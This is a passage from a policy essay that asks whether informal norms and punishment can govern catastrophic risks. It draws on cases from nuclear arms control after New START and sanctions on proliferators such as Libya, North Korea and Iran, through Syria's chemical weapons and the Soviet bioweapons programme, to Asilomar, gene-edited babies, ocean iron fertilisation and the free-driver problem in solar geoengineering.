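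Williams and colleagues' experts favoured modest policies. The median expert thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 per cent, and reviews of each country's protections against accidental use would cut it by 20 per cent. The experts expected a package of six policies to halve it. The Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) reports that respondents gave less weight to better-known proposals, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. None of these policies requires a world authority, so a defender of muddling through can support them. But the experts gave both the network and the reviews only a 15 per cent chance of happening.

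### The end of New START

By late 2026 the nuclear order was more informal than it had been in decades. The 2010 New START treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each country inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

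Talks on a replacement had not begun by December. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, and his administration wanted a new agreement that included China. China has consistently refused to join three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. In September, the Kremlin said negotiations would take a long time and should already have started, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

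On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on this in 1985, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes no plan for arms control talks and reports that Putin admitted nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions. The Arms Control Association was unimpressed, noting that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

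In 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev followed their statement with a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. Without limits or inspections, each government has to estimate the other's forces from satellites and spies, and a cautious planner will tend to assume the worst. Secure submarines should still deter a deliberate attack, whatever the number of warheads. The greater loss is probably the routine contact that helped each side understand what the other was doing, which matters most when a warning system detects something unexplained.

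Restraint on nuclear testing has so far held up better. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has 188 signatories but has never entered into force, because nine key states have not ratified it. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that no state is openly violating it and that its worldwide network of monitoring stations works better than its negotiators expected. The stations can reliably detect large explosions, so a state could not test a large weapon in secret.

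In 2026 the United States accused China of having conducted a very small nuclear test in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive. The accusation remains unresolved because the test-ban treaty, which would allow inspectors to visit the site at short notice, is not in force. Trump had already ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries in 2025, although Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains the American arsenal, set off a conventional underground explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones.

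A government can break the moratorium by mistake, in response to a test that never took place. Better instruments would help prevent this. So would voluntary steps by the nuclear states to show that there is no forbidden activity at their test sites, which the Arms Control Association and other experts proposed in 2005. The association expects that an American nuclear explosion would probably lead other countries to test as well.

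## Has punishing states that break the rules worked?

Even if China did carry out the small test that the United States alleges, it may never be punished. But the case for muddling through assumes that other states will normally detect a serious breach and punish it. Governments have tried to do this for half a century, against states that sought nuclear weapons and states that made or used chemical and biological ones. Threats have worked well against countries that depended on whoever made the threat. Punishment has worked much less well against governments that had already decided to take the risk, and it has sometimes made the next violation harder to detect.

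### Why the successes are hard to see

Alarmed that the United States was withdrawing troops, South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. He also arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials found out, and warned in 1975 that going ahead would endanger the alliance and loans for South Korea's power reactors. South Korea cancelled the plant in early 1976.

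Taiwan gave in to similar pressure in 1977 but secretly continued some of the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been passing information to the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that most of the successes of sanctions go unseen. In the late 1970s Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Leaders who relied on American trade and protection could now expect sanctions if they started a weapons programme, so they tended not to start one. The governments that went ahead anyway were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions did not stop them.

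This selection effect can make a good policy look useless. Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States, and the threat of American sanctions is enough to stop them. The other five start programmes and continue them despite sanctions. Anyone who counts only the cases where the United States imposed sanctions will find no successes in five attempts, although the policy prevented 15 of the 20 programmes.

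Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. Nearly a dozen states began a programme between 1960 and 1980, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Only a couple have done so since, Iran and Iraq, and neither depended much on the United States. At the earlier pace, roughly another dozen would have started by 2000. In a doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller found that threats can also stop a programme that is already running, but only if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

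Civil nuclear power makes it easier to enforce the rules against nuclear weapons, even though it might seem to bring a country closer to a bomb. Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that it attracts monitoring and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. More than 15 countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened in the 1950s, but only five of them began seeking them after they had an energy programme, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017).

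Other things besides sanctions changed in the 1970s. Four scholars who review Miller's later book on the subject in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) mostly accept that sanctions mattered. But Julia Macdonald notes that the main exporters of nuclear technology began to restrict sales at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. American protection also reduced the demand for bombs. Gartzke and Kroenig cite evidence that countries with a nuclear ally have less reason to build their own weapons, and Bell et al. (2023) count alliances, arms transfers and troops abroad among the tools the United States used to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

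Andrew Coe's objection in the roundtable, that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, matters most for muddling through. He argues that if the United States had let its friends build bombs, the Soviets would have let theirs do the same, and each superpower would have lost influence without gaining an advantage. They therefore worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If Coe is right, our best record of informal punishment depended on two rivals sharing a goal, which they might not do with a technology that each would like its own allies to have.

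### Libya and its suppliers

Libya is the clearest case of a hostile government giving up a nuclear programme under pressure. It had been under sanctions for years, mainly for its part in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's officials opened secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October the two countries intercepted a ship carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Gaddafi renounced nuclear and chemical weapons in December, and foreign teams began removing the most sensitive equipment within weeks.

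People still disagree about whether the sanctions, the intercepted ship or the invasion of Iraq that March did most to persuade Gaddafi. Jacob (2023) compares Libya with Iraq, Taiwan and Iran and finds that sanctions have sometimes helped to end programmes by cutting their resources or changing the government's motives. It also helped that Gaddafi was not giving up much, because Libya had bought a lot of equipment but got very little of it to work.

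The parts came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through workshops and front companies in places such as Dubai and Malaysia. Western intelligence agencies watched parts of the network for years before breaking it up.

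Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest, and foreign investigators never got to question him in person. Pakistan itself faced almost no penalty because the United States wanted its help against al-Qaeda, an example of how, in an informal order, a state that others need can protect even the worst offenders.

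Gaddafi's reward did not last. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korean officials said publicly that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenceless. A dictator considering a similar bargain would find little comfort in the fact that NATO intervened to protect civilians, or that Libya might never have managed to build a bomb.

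### Israel's strike on Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, had found no violation. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, but Israel suffered little more than a short delay in deliveries of American fighter aircraft.

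Supporters of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that before the attack Iraq was drifting towards the option of a weapon but had no dedicated programme to build one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme that relied on enriching uranium instead of on a reactor. That route was slower and Iraq managed it badly, yet within a decade the country was close to being able to make a bomb.

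Both sides may be partly right, since the raid removed the quickest route to a weapon and gave Saddam a stronger reason to want one. The new programme was also much harder to detect, and inspectors discovered its size only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let them in.

The inspectors then spent years dismantling what they found, supported by sanctions that impoverished ordinary Iraqis. By the end of the 1990s, these efforts had rid Iraq of the weapons. The American government did not believe this, partly because Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure, and the United States invaded in 2003. The enforcers had failed to detect a real programme in the 1980s, and then failed to recognise that it was gone.

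### How North Korea got away with it

In 1992, samples taken by IAEA inspectors showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. Two years later the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, the capital of an American ally. The administration settled for a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

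The Security Council imposed sanctions that eventually covered most of North Korea's exports. China, the country's biggest trading partner by far, voted for them but never enforced them hard enough to threaten the regime, since a collapse could send refugees over the border and bring American troops closer. In 2024 Russia, which was firing North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported violations, making them harder to detect and punish.

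Such a regime has little to lose from American sanctions and can pass the hardship on to its people, so its defiance fits Miller's theory, though it still surprised many scholars. According to Saunders and colleagues, Miller and Vipin Narang wrote about why most theories of international relations had not accounted for North Korea's success. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) notes that the country has defied decades of sanctions, and considers both the unintended risks of such measures and their chances of success.

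### Iran since June 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted close inspection and strict limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what power reactors need.

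On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the inspectors never reached the plant. The 12-day campaign, which the United States later joined, destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since.

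Diplomatic penalties followed. UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September under "snapback", a procedure that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank. In November the IAEA's board demanded that Iran account for the missing uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

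The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while talks were under way. Two days earlier, Iran had reportedly offered to pause enrichment for several years, stockpile no enriched uranium gas and accept broad inspections. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* bases this on officials' descriptions, not on the text of the offer. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion (2026), contributors attributed the war more to Iran's conventional weapons and its brutal suppression of protests than to any new nuclear development. One of them, Mohammad Ayatollahi Tabaar, said Iran's leaders had expected an attack with or without a nuclear agreement.

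An expectation like that stops a threat from working, because a threat deters only if compliance makes punishment less likely. Suppose a government sees a 60 per cent chance of attack if it works on a bomb and a 10 per cent chance if it stops. The difference gives it a strong reason to stop. If it sees a 60 per cent chance either way, the threat gives it no reason to stop, and it may conclude that only a finished bomb would lower the risk. Miller (2019) made a similar argument about sanctions and recommended prompt relief for states that comply, even if other quarrels continue.

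A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum that both presidents signed on 17 June. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and the United States promised in return to end its sanctions. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, considered the document mainly a way to halt a war that Trump no longer wanted to fight. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that the truce broke down within two weeks.

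By mid-November the United States and Iran were in a stalemate, Nakhoul and Irish (2026) report in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*. Trump was relying on a naval blockade and had held off more bombing because he believed it would not change the outcome and could provoke attacks on Gulf energy facilities. On 20 November he said Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026).

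The strikes have set Iran back. It has no known bomb and has lost most of its known enrichment capacity. But in February the IAEA estimated that Isfahan held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten weapons after further enrichment, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small hidden plant could do the rest.

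Much of this material is probably under rubble, though nobody outside Iran can check. In the three months before the IAEA board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told reporters that Iran may have moved centrifuges to an undeclared site (Defense One, 2026). Construction sped up between the two wars at "Pickaxe Mountain", a deeply buried site that inspectors have never visited, according to *MOUs Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal* (2026) from JINSA, an American group that favours pressure on Iran.

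Before June 2025 the inspectors knew roughly how much of this uranium Iran had and where it was. The bombing shrank Iran's programme, but the inspectors can no longer monitor what is left. According to PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), Iran's leaders now have to choose between accepting limits and restarting work on a warhead. If they choose the warhead, outsiders are now less likely to notice in time.

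### Chemical weapons in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" and prepared to strike the Syrian government. Russia, an ally of the government, then proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, and by June 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

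Obama's threat to strike Syria achieved far more than the planned strikes could have, because missiles cannot safely destroy 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. But Bashar al-Assad's government hid part of its programme and began dropping chlorine, which countries may own for industry but not use as a weapon. The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to 2018 and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. Around nine in ten took place after the Ghouta attack.

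After sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the attack came from. Aircraft were flying from it again within about a day. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, and the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to chemical weapons.

Reports of chemical attacks became rare after that. The second strike may have deterred Assad, but it's hard to be sure, because Douma's rebels surrendered almost immediately and the government had less need of such weapons once it had won most of the war. Western governments limited the strikes to avoid hitting Russian forces, so they never threatened anything Assad valued as much as victory.

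The inspectors were more successful at establishing who was responsible. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun and blamed the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame itself. Its investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine on Douma, a finding that Russia rejects.

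In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for gassing civilians but one they had never imposed before. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back. They listed more than 100 sites that might have been part of the chemical weapons programme, compared with the 27 Assad had declared.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke in secret

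The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with the Soviet Union as one of its three official guardians. By then Soviet leaders had already set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation at the centre of the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused them of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but it could not send inspectors, and some eminent Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. When scientists were able to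 visit the city, they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Real knowledge of the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev but did not make it public at the time, because they were negotiating the end of the Cold War with him and did not want to weaken him. Russia later agreed to mutual visits, but these ended in the mid-1990s without any access to its military laboratories. The most serious known violation of an arms control treaty led to no sanctions.

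The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the Soviet programme. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 but had no way to prove it, and some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

Compliance with the ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a weapon, and a laboratory can clean one out in hours. States tried to negotiate an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reports that in 2019 the OPCW, which implements the chemical weapons treaty, had about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €70 million, while the biological convention had a support unit of three people.

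In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on strengthening it, including through verification. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it didn't. Such groups work by consensus, so one country can delay the rest.

### Who gets punished, and who pays

Powerful states and their friends often escape punishment. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment plant, but restored it on a much larger scale two years later, when Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and ten years later received an exemption from the rules on nuclear trade. In Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, Jayita Sarkar points out that the Chinese and Indian tests frightened American officials in a way that British, French and Israeli weapons never did.

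Kaplow (2015) offers a more charitable explanation than favouritism, arguing that states decide whom to punish partly by looking at the offender's other treaty memberships, which reveal what it wants. A country that has joined most of the related agreements may have made a mistake or yielded to a passing temptation, so pressure is likely to work. This makes sense if membership is a reliable sign of a country's intentions, but the Soviet Union had helped write the treaty it was breaking, and Libya, Iraq and Iran had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

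Punishment also depends heavily on the United States being willing to bear the burden. By the spring, the 2026 war with Iran had cost it more than $25 billion and 13 of its soldiers had died, according to *Iran’s Nuclear Dust Clouds US Radioactive Diplomacy*, by the Saudi research institute Rasanah. Sanctions are cheaper, particularly for the country that controls access to the dollar. The historian Bret Devereaux notes in *The Status Quo Coalition* that most countries neither impose sanctions on Russia nor help it evade them. Countries that have not joined, such as India and China, may still have to respect the sanctions to keep their access to capital markets.

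The threat of losing American business is one answer to the free-rider problem, since a bank in a neutral country will enforce a rule it doesn't care about to keep that business. But the threat only works while the United States wants to enforce the rule, and nobody can use the same threat against the United States.

What other governments learn from these cases probably depends on how far their own programmes have gone. A leader who has not started one can see how Iran and Iraq suffered for theirs, and Miller's data suggest that most are deterred. A leader who is halfway to a bomb can see that Gaddafi stopped and lost power, that Iran held back from building one and suffered two bombing campaigns, and that North Korea finished and was left alone. Publicizing violations can also either discourage or encourage weapons programmes. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) gives the usual argument for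 exposing violations, that it makes punishment possible and reassures states that comply. But if the exposed violator goes unpunished, its neighbours learn that they may need a weapon of their own.

### How informal was any of this?

Few of these cases are purely informal, as the table shows.

| Case | Rule in force | Main source of detection | Who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (ratified in 1975) | American intelligence | United States (by threat) |
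| Iraq, 1981 | Same treaty, with no finding of a breach | Israeli intelligence | Israel |
| Libya, 2003 | Same treaty | American and British intelligence | UN members and the United States, mostly over terrorism |
| North Korea, from 1992 | Same treaty until 2003 | IAEA inspectors, then earthquake sensors | UN members, unevenly |
| Iran, from 2025 | Same treaty | IAEA inspectors and foreign intelligence | Israel, the United States and UN members |
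| Syria, from 2013 | Chemical Weapons Convention | UN and OPCW inspectors | United States, Britain and France |
| Soviet Union, 1975–91 | Biological Weapons Convention | A defector | Nobody |

A treaty defined the offence in almost every case, and inspectors often supplied the best evidence. The record therefore provides little evidence about how well states would enforce unwritten rules.

A defender of muddling through can reply that the treaties had little effect. A Stanton Foundation memo surveys scholarly accounts of why states seek or give up nuclear weapons and notes that most treat the Non-Proliferation Treaty as marginal or irrelevant. Formal bodies can even do harm. Gartzke and Kroenig cite a study that found the IAEA's technical aid, meant for peaceful uses, makes a country more likely to seek the bomb.

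This reply is somewhat convincing for South Korea and Taiwan, where American protection would have mattered with or without a treaty, but much less so for detection. Without a treaty, inspectors would have had no right to take the samples that exposed North Korea in 1992 or to count Iran's uranium before 2025. Governments without inspectors have to rely on intelligence, which in these cases often meant waiting for someone to defect. One scientist revealed Taiwan's second attempt, and another, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed the Soviet biological programme when he defected 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

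## Can scientists restrain one another?

Scientists usually hear what their colleagues are planning long before any government does, even when nobody defects. They also control much of what a colleague wants, including jobs, grants, publication and praise. A scientific field has fairly few members, who expect to deal with one another for decades and can often see who did what, so it seems well suited to informal order. Researchers have used their power over colleagues several times since 1974 to hold back work that frightened them. It has worked best on people who depend on the profession, and even then governments have often imposed the heaviest penalties.

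### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg shelved the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found easy ways to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species.

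In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, all scientists complied.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February to decide how to end the pause. Some of the most famous disliked the idea of restrictions. Joshua Lederberg feared that guidelines would become law, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the work to resume without special rules. Lawyers at the meeting pointed out that a scientist whose bacteria made a technician ill could be sued, which seems to have made the participants take the risks more seriously. In the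 end almost everyone accepted that each experiment needed containment to match its risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the agreed principles, which combined secure laboratories with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. It also advised that a few experiments not be done at all for the time being.

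These rules were voluntary for just over a year. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, turned them into detailed guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Private companies were exempt, though most promised to comply. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none.

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was penalised for breaking the condition. In 1980 he used recombinant DNA to treat two patients with a severe inherited anaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He had to give up a senior post and lost several federal grants. Working abroad did not protect him, because his funding came from the United States.

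Morone and Woodhouse reported in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) that researchers had done thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to health. Both had worked for Lindblom at Yale and were looking for signs that American society handled risky technologies more intelligently than its critics believed. NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and exempted most experiments within a few years, and no epidemic followed, so the work was probably much safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop their work and agree on rules, but rather weak evidence that such rules would contain something truly dangerous.

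Scientists also gave up little by complying. The pause lasted about seven months, and since everybody stopped, nobody fell behind their rivals. In the repeated game, the payoff for defecting was only slightly larger than the payoff for cooperating.

Soviet weapons researchers did not hold back. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, where the organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, while their government was setting up Biopreparat. Its laboratories later engineered plague and anthrax bacteria that resisted antibiotics, the kind of work the 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone. Colleagues abroad could not shame these researchers, because their work was secret and they worked for the state.

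### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. The edits were meant to disable the gene CCR5, which most strains of HIV need to infect a cell. Scientists had feared such an experiment for years, because editing can cause unintended changes that a child would carry for life and might pass on. The girls stood to gain very little, since doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his children.

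More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within about a day, and the university fired He Jiankui in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. China had guidelines against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but no criminal law specifically against it. It adopted one in December 2020, which took effect the following March.

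The condemnation came too late to prevent anything, although several people could have spoken up sooner. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy that April. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not hear any more about it. Others privately tried to talk He Jiankui out of the plan. Each had reasons to keep quiet, such as respecting a confidence or being unsure whom to tell, and none of them made the secret public. This is the same bystander's problem as in the public goods games, but with much more at stake.

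Concern for reputation also gave He Jiankui a motive to go ahead. He had hired an American publicist and recorded videos to announce the births, apparently expecting fame. In a field that honours whoever does something first, the desire for recognition can restrain scientists, but it will sometimes tempt them to go ahead.

The punishment probably deterred imitators for a while. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for a pregnancy. The health ministry called this premature, and he did not go ahead. As far as outsiders know, nobody has started another such pregnancy since He Jiankui's experiment, which also produced a third child. It's hard to say how much of this restraint was due to fear of professional disgrace and how much to fear of prison.

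### Investors who like the idea

In 2025, people outside universities put the norm under pressure. That May, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to make babies. Journalists also found three American start-ups that year that wanted to develop the technique: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had said which diseases it would target, though both intended to use newer and supposedly more precise tools than He Jiankui's.

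Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called heritable editing dangerous and misguided and said ventures pursuing it should not go forward. Such criticism could end a young academic's career. But the company Preventive had already raised $30 million, and WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* names Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Sam Altman of OpenAI among its backers.

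The industry is still small and fragile. Undark (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after about four months of work, and that one founder, Cathy Tie, blamed a problem among the co-founders. Tie told WIRED that she had returned the investors' money and planned to start another company to do some of the same work faster. Preventive and another company, Origin Genomics, were still pursuing embryo editing in May, according to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026).

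The law is a bigger obstacle for them than disapproval. Making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, and a reporter who had investigated Preventive told KQED that the company has therefore explored doing its research elsewhere, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. She could not find out whether its clients would be Americans. If they are, the national bans will mainly add the cost of travel rather than stop them. Nobody expects an edited baby to cause a catastrophe, but the case is a useful test of whether a professional norm survives when somebody else is willing to pay for work that breaks it.

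### A hundred tonnes of iron

Russ George, an American businessman, had tested a different norm in July 2012. Large parts of the ocean have plenty of nutrients but little iron, so adding iron there makes plankton bloom. The plankton take up carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. George persuaded the village of Old Massett, on the islands of Haida Gwaii off western Canada, to put about C$2.5 million into a project to revive its salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. The village's company spread roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific, far more than any scientific experiment had used.

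Oceanographers feared toxic blooms, loss of oxygen in the water and lasting changes to the food web. They also complained that the project was too badly designed for anyone to learn much from it. Satellites showed a large bloom, but nobody has established that it helped the salmon, removed much carbon for long or did lasting damage.

George had met this opposition before. His earlier company, Planktos, planned to fertilise the sea near the Galápagos Islands but gave up in 2008, when campaigners' objections helped to scare off investors. Informal pressure worked, but only until George found new funding. After the 2012 project became public, Canadian officials searched the office of the company running it, and the company removed George. The investigation led to no conviction.

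The rules in force were weak. In 2008, parties to the international treaties on dumping at sea agreed that only legitimate research should go ahead, but the agreement was not binding. In 2013 they adopted an amendment to one of those treaties, the London Protocol, that would be binding once two-thirds of its parties accepted it. By 2025 only a handful of more than 50 had done so. Commercial fertilisation on that scale has not caught on, though this may be because buyers of carbon credits want proof that the carbon stays down, which is hard to supply.

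### When the keenest actor decides for everyone

Cooling the planet without other people's consent would be much easier. Large volcanic eruptions put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight, and aircraft could do the same. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme to slow warming this way would cost a little over $2 billion a year for its first 15 years. Dozens of governments and some individuals could afford that.

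Cutting emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so countries free-ride and too little gets done. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2012) pointed out that cooling the planet poses the opposite problem, because it costs so little that one state that believed itself in peril could do it alone. He called this the "free-driver" problem. When an act is cheap and affects everyone, whoever wants the most of it sets the level for all.

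Suppose five countries want the world to be cooler by 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5°C respectively. Each country suffers one unit of harm for every tenth of a degree below its preferred amount of cooling and three for every tenth above it, since too much cooling could ruin harvests or shift the rains. Cooling costs almost nothing, and no country can cancel another's cooling.

| Cooling | How it comes about | Total harm to the five countries |
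|---|---|---|
| 0°C | Nobody acts | 36 |
| 0.5°C | At least four of the five must agree to any increase | 23 |
| 0.6°C | At least three of the five must agree | 26 |
| 1.5°C | The keenest country acts alone | 117 |

The country that wants the most cooling goes all the way to 1.5°C and gains 15 units. The other four lose 96 in total, leaving the five together much worse off than if nobody had acted. No country has made a mistake, unlike in the unilateralist's curse, where the actor who most underestimates a risk goes ahead. If each tenth of a degree of cooling instead cost the country providing it two units, no country would act alone, and the old problem of too little action would return.

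Weitzman proposes requiring a supermajority vote for any increase in cooling. In this example the right threshold is three-quarters, because too much cooling does three times as much harm as too little. With five countries, that means four votes. The rule leads to the level of cooling that does the least total harm, but it requires a body that can make the country that wants the most cooling accept the result.

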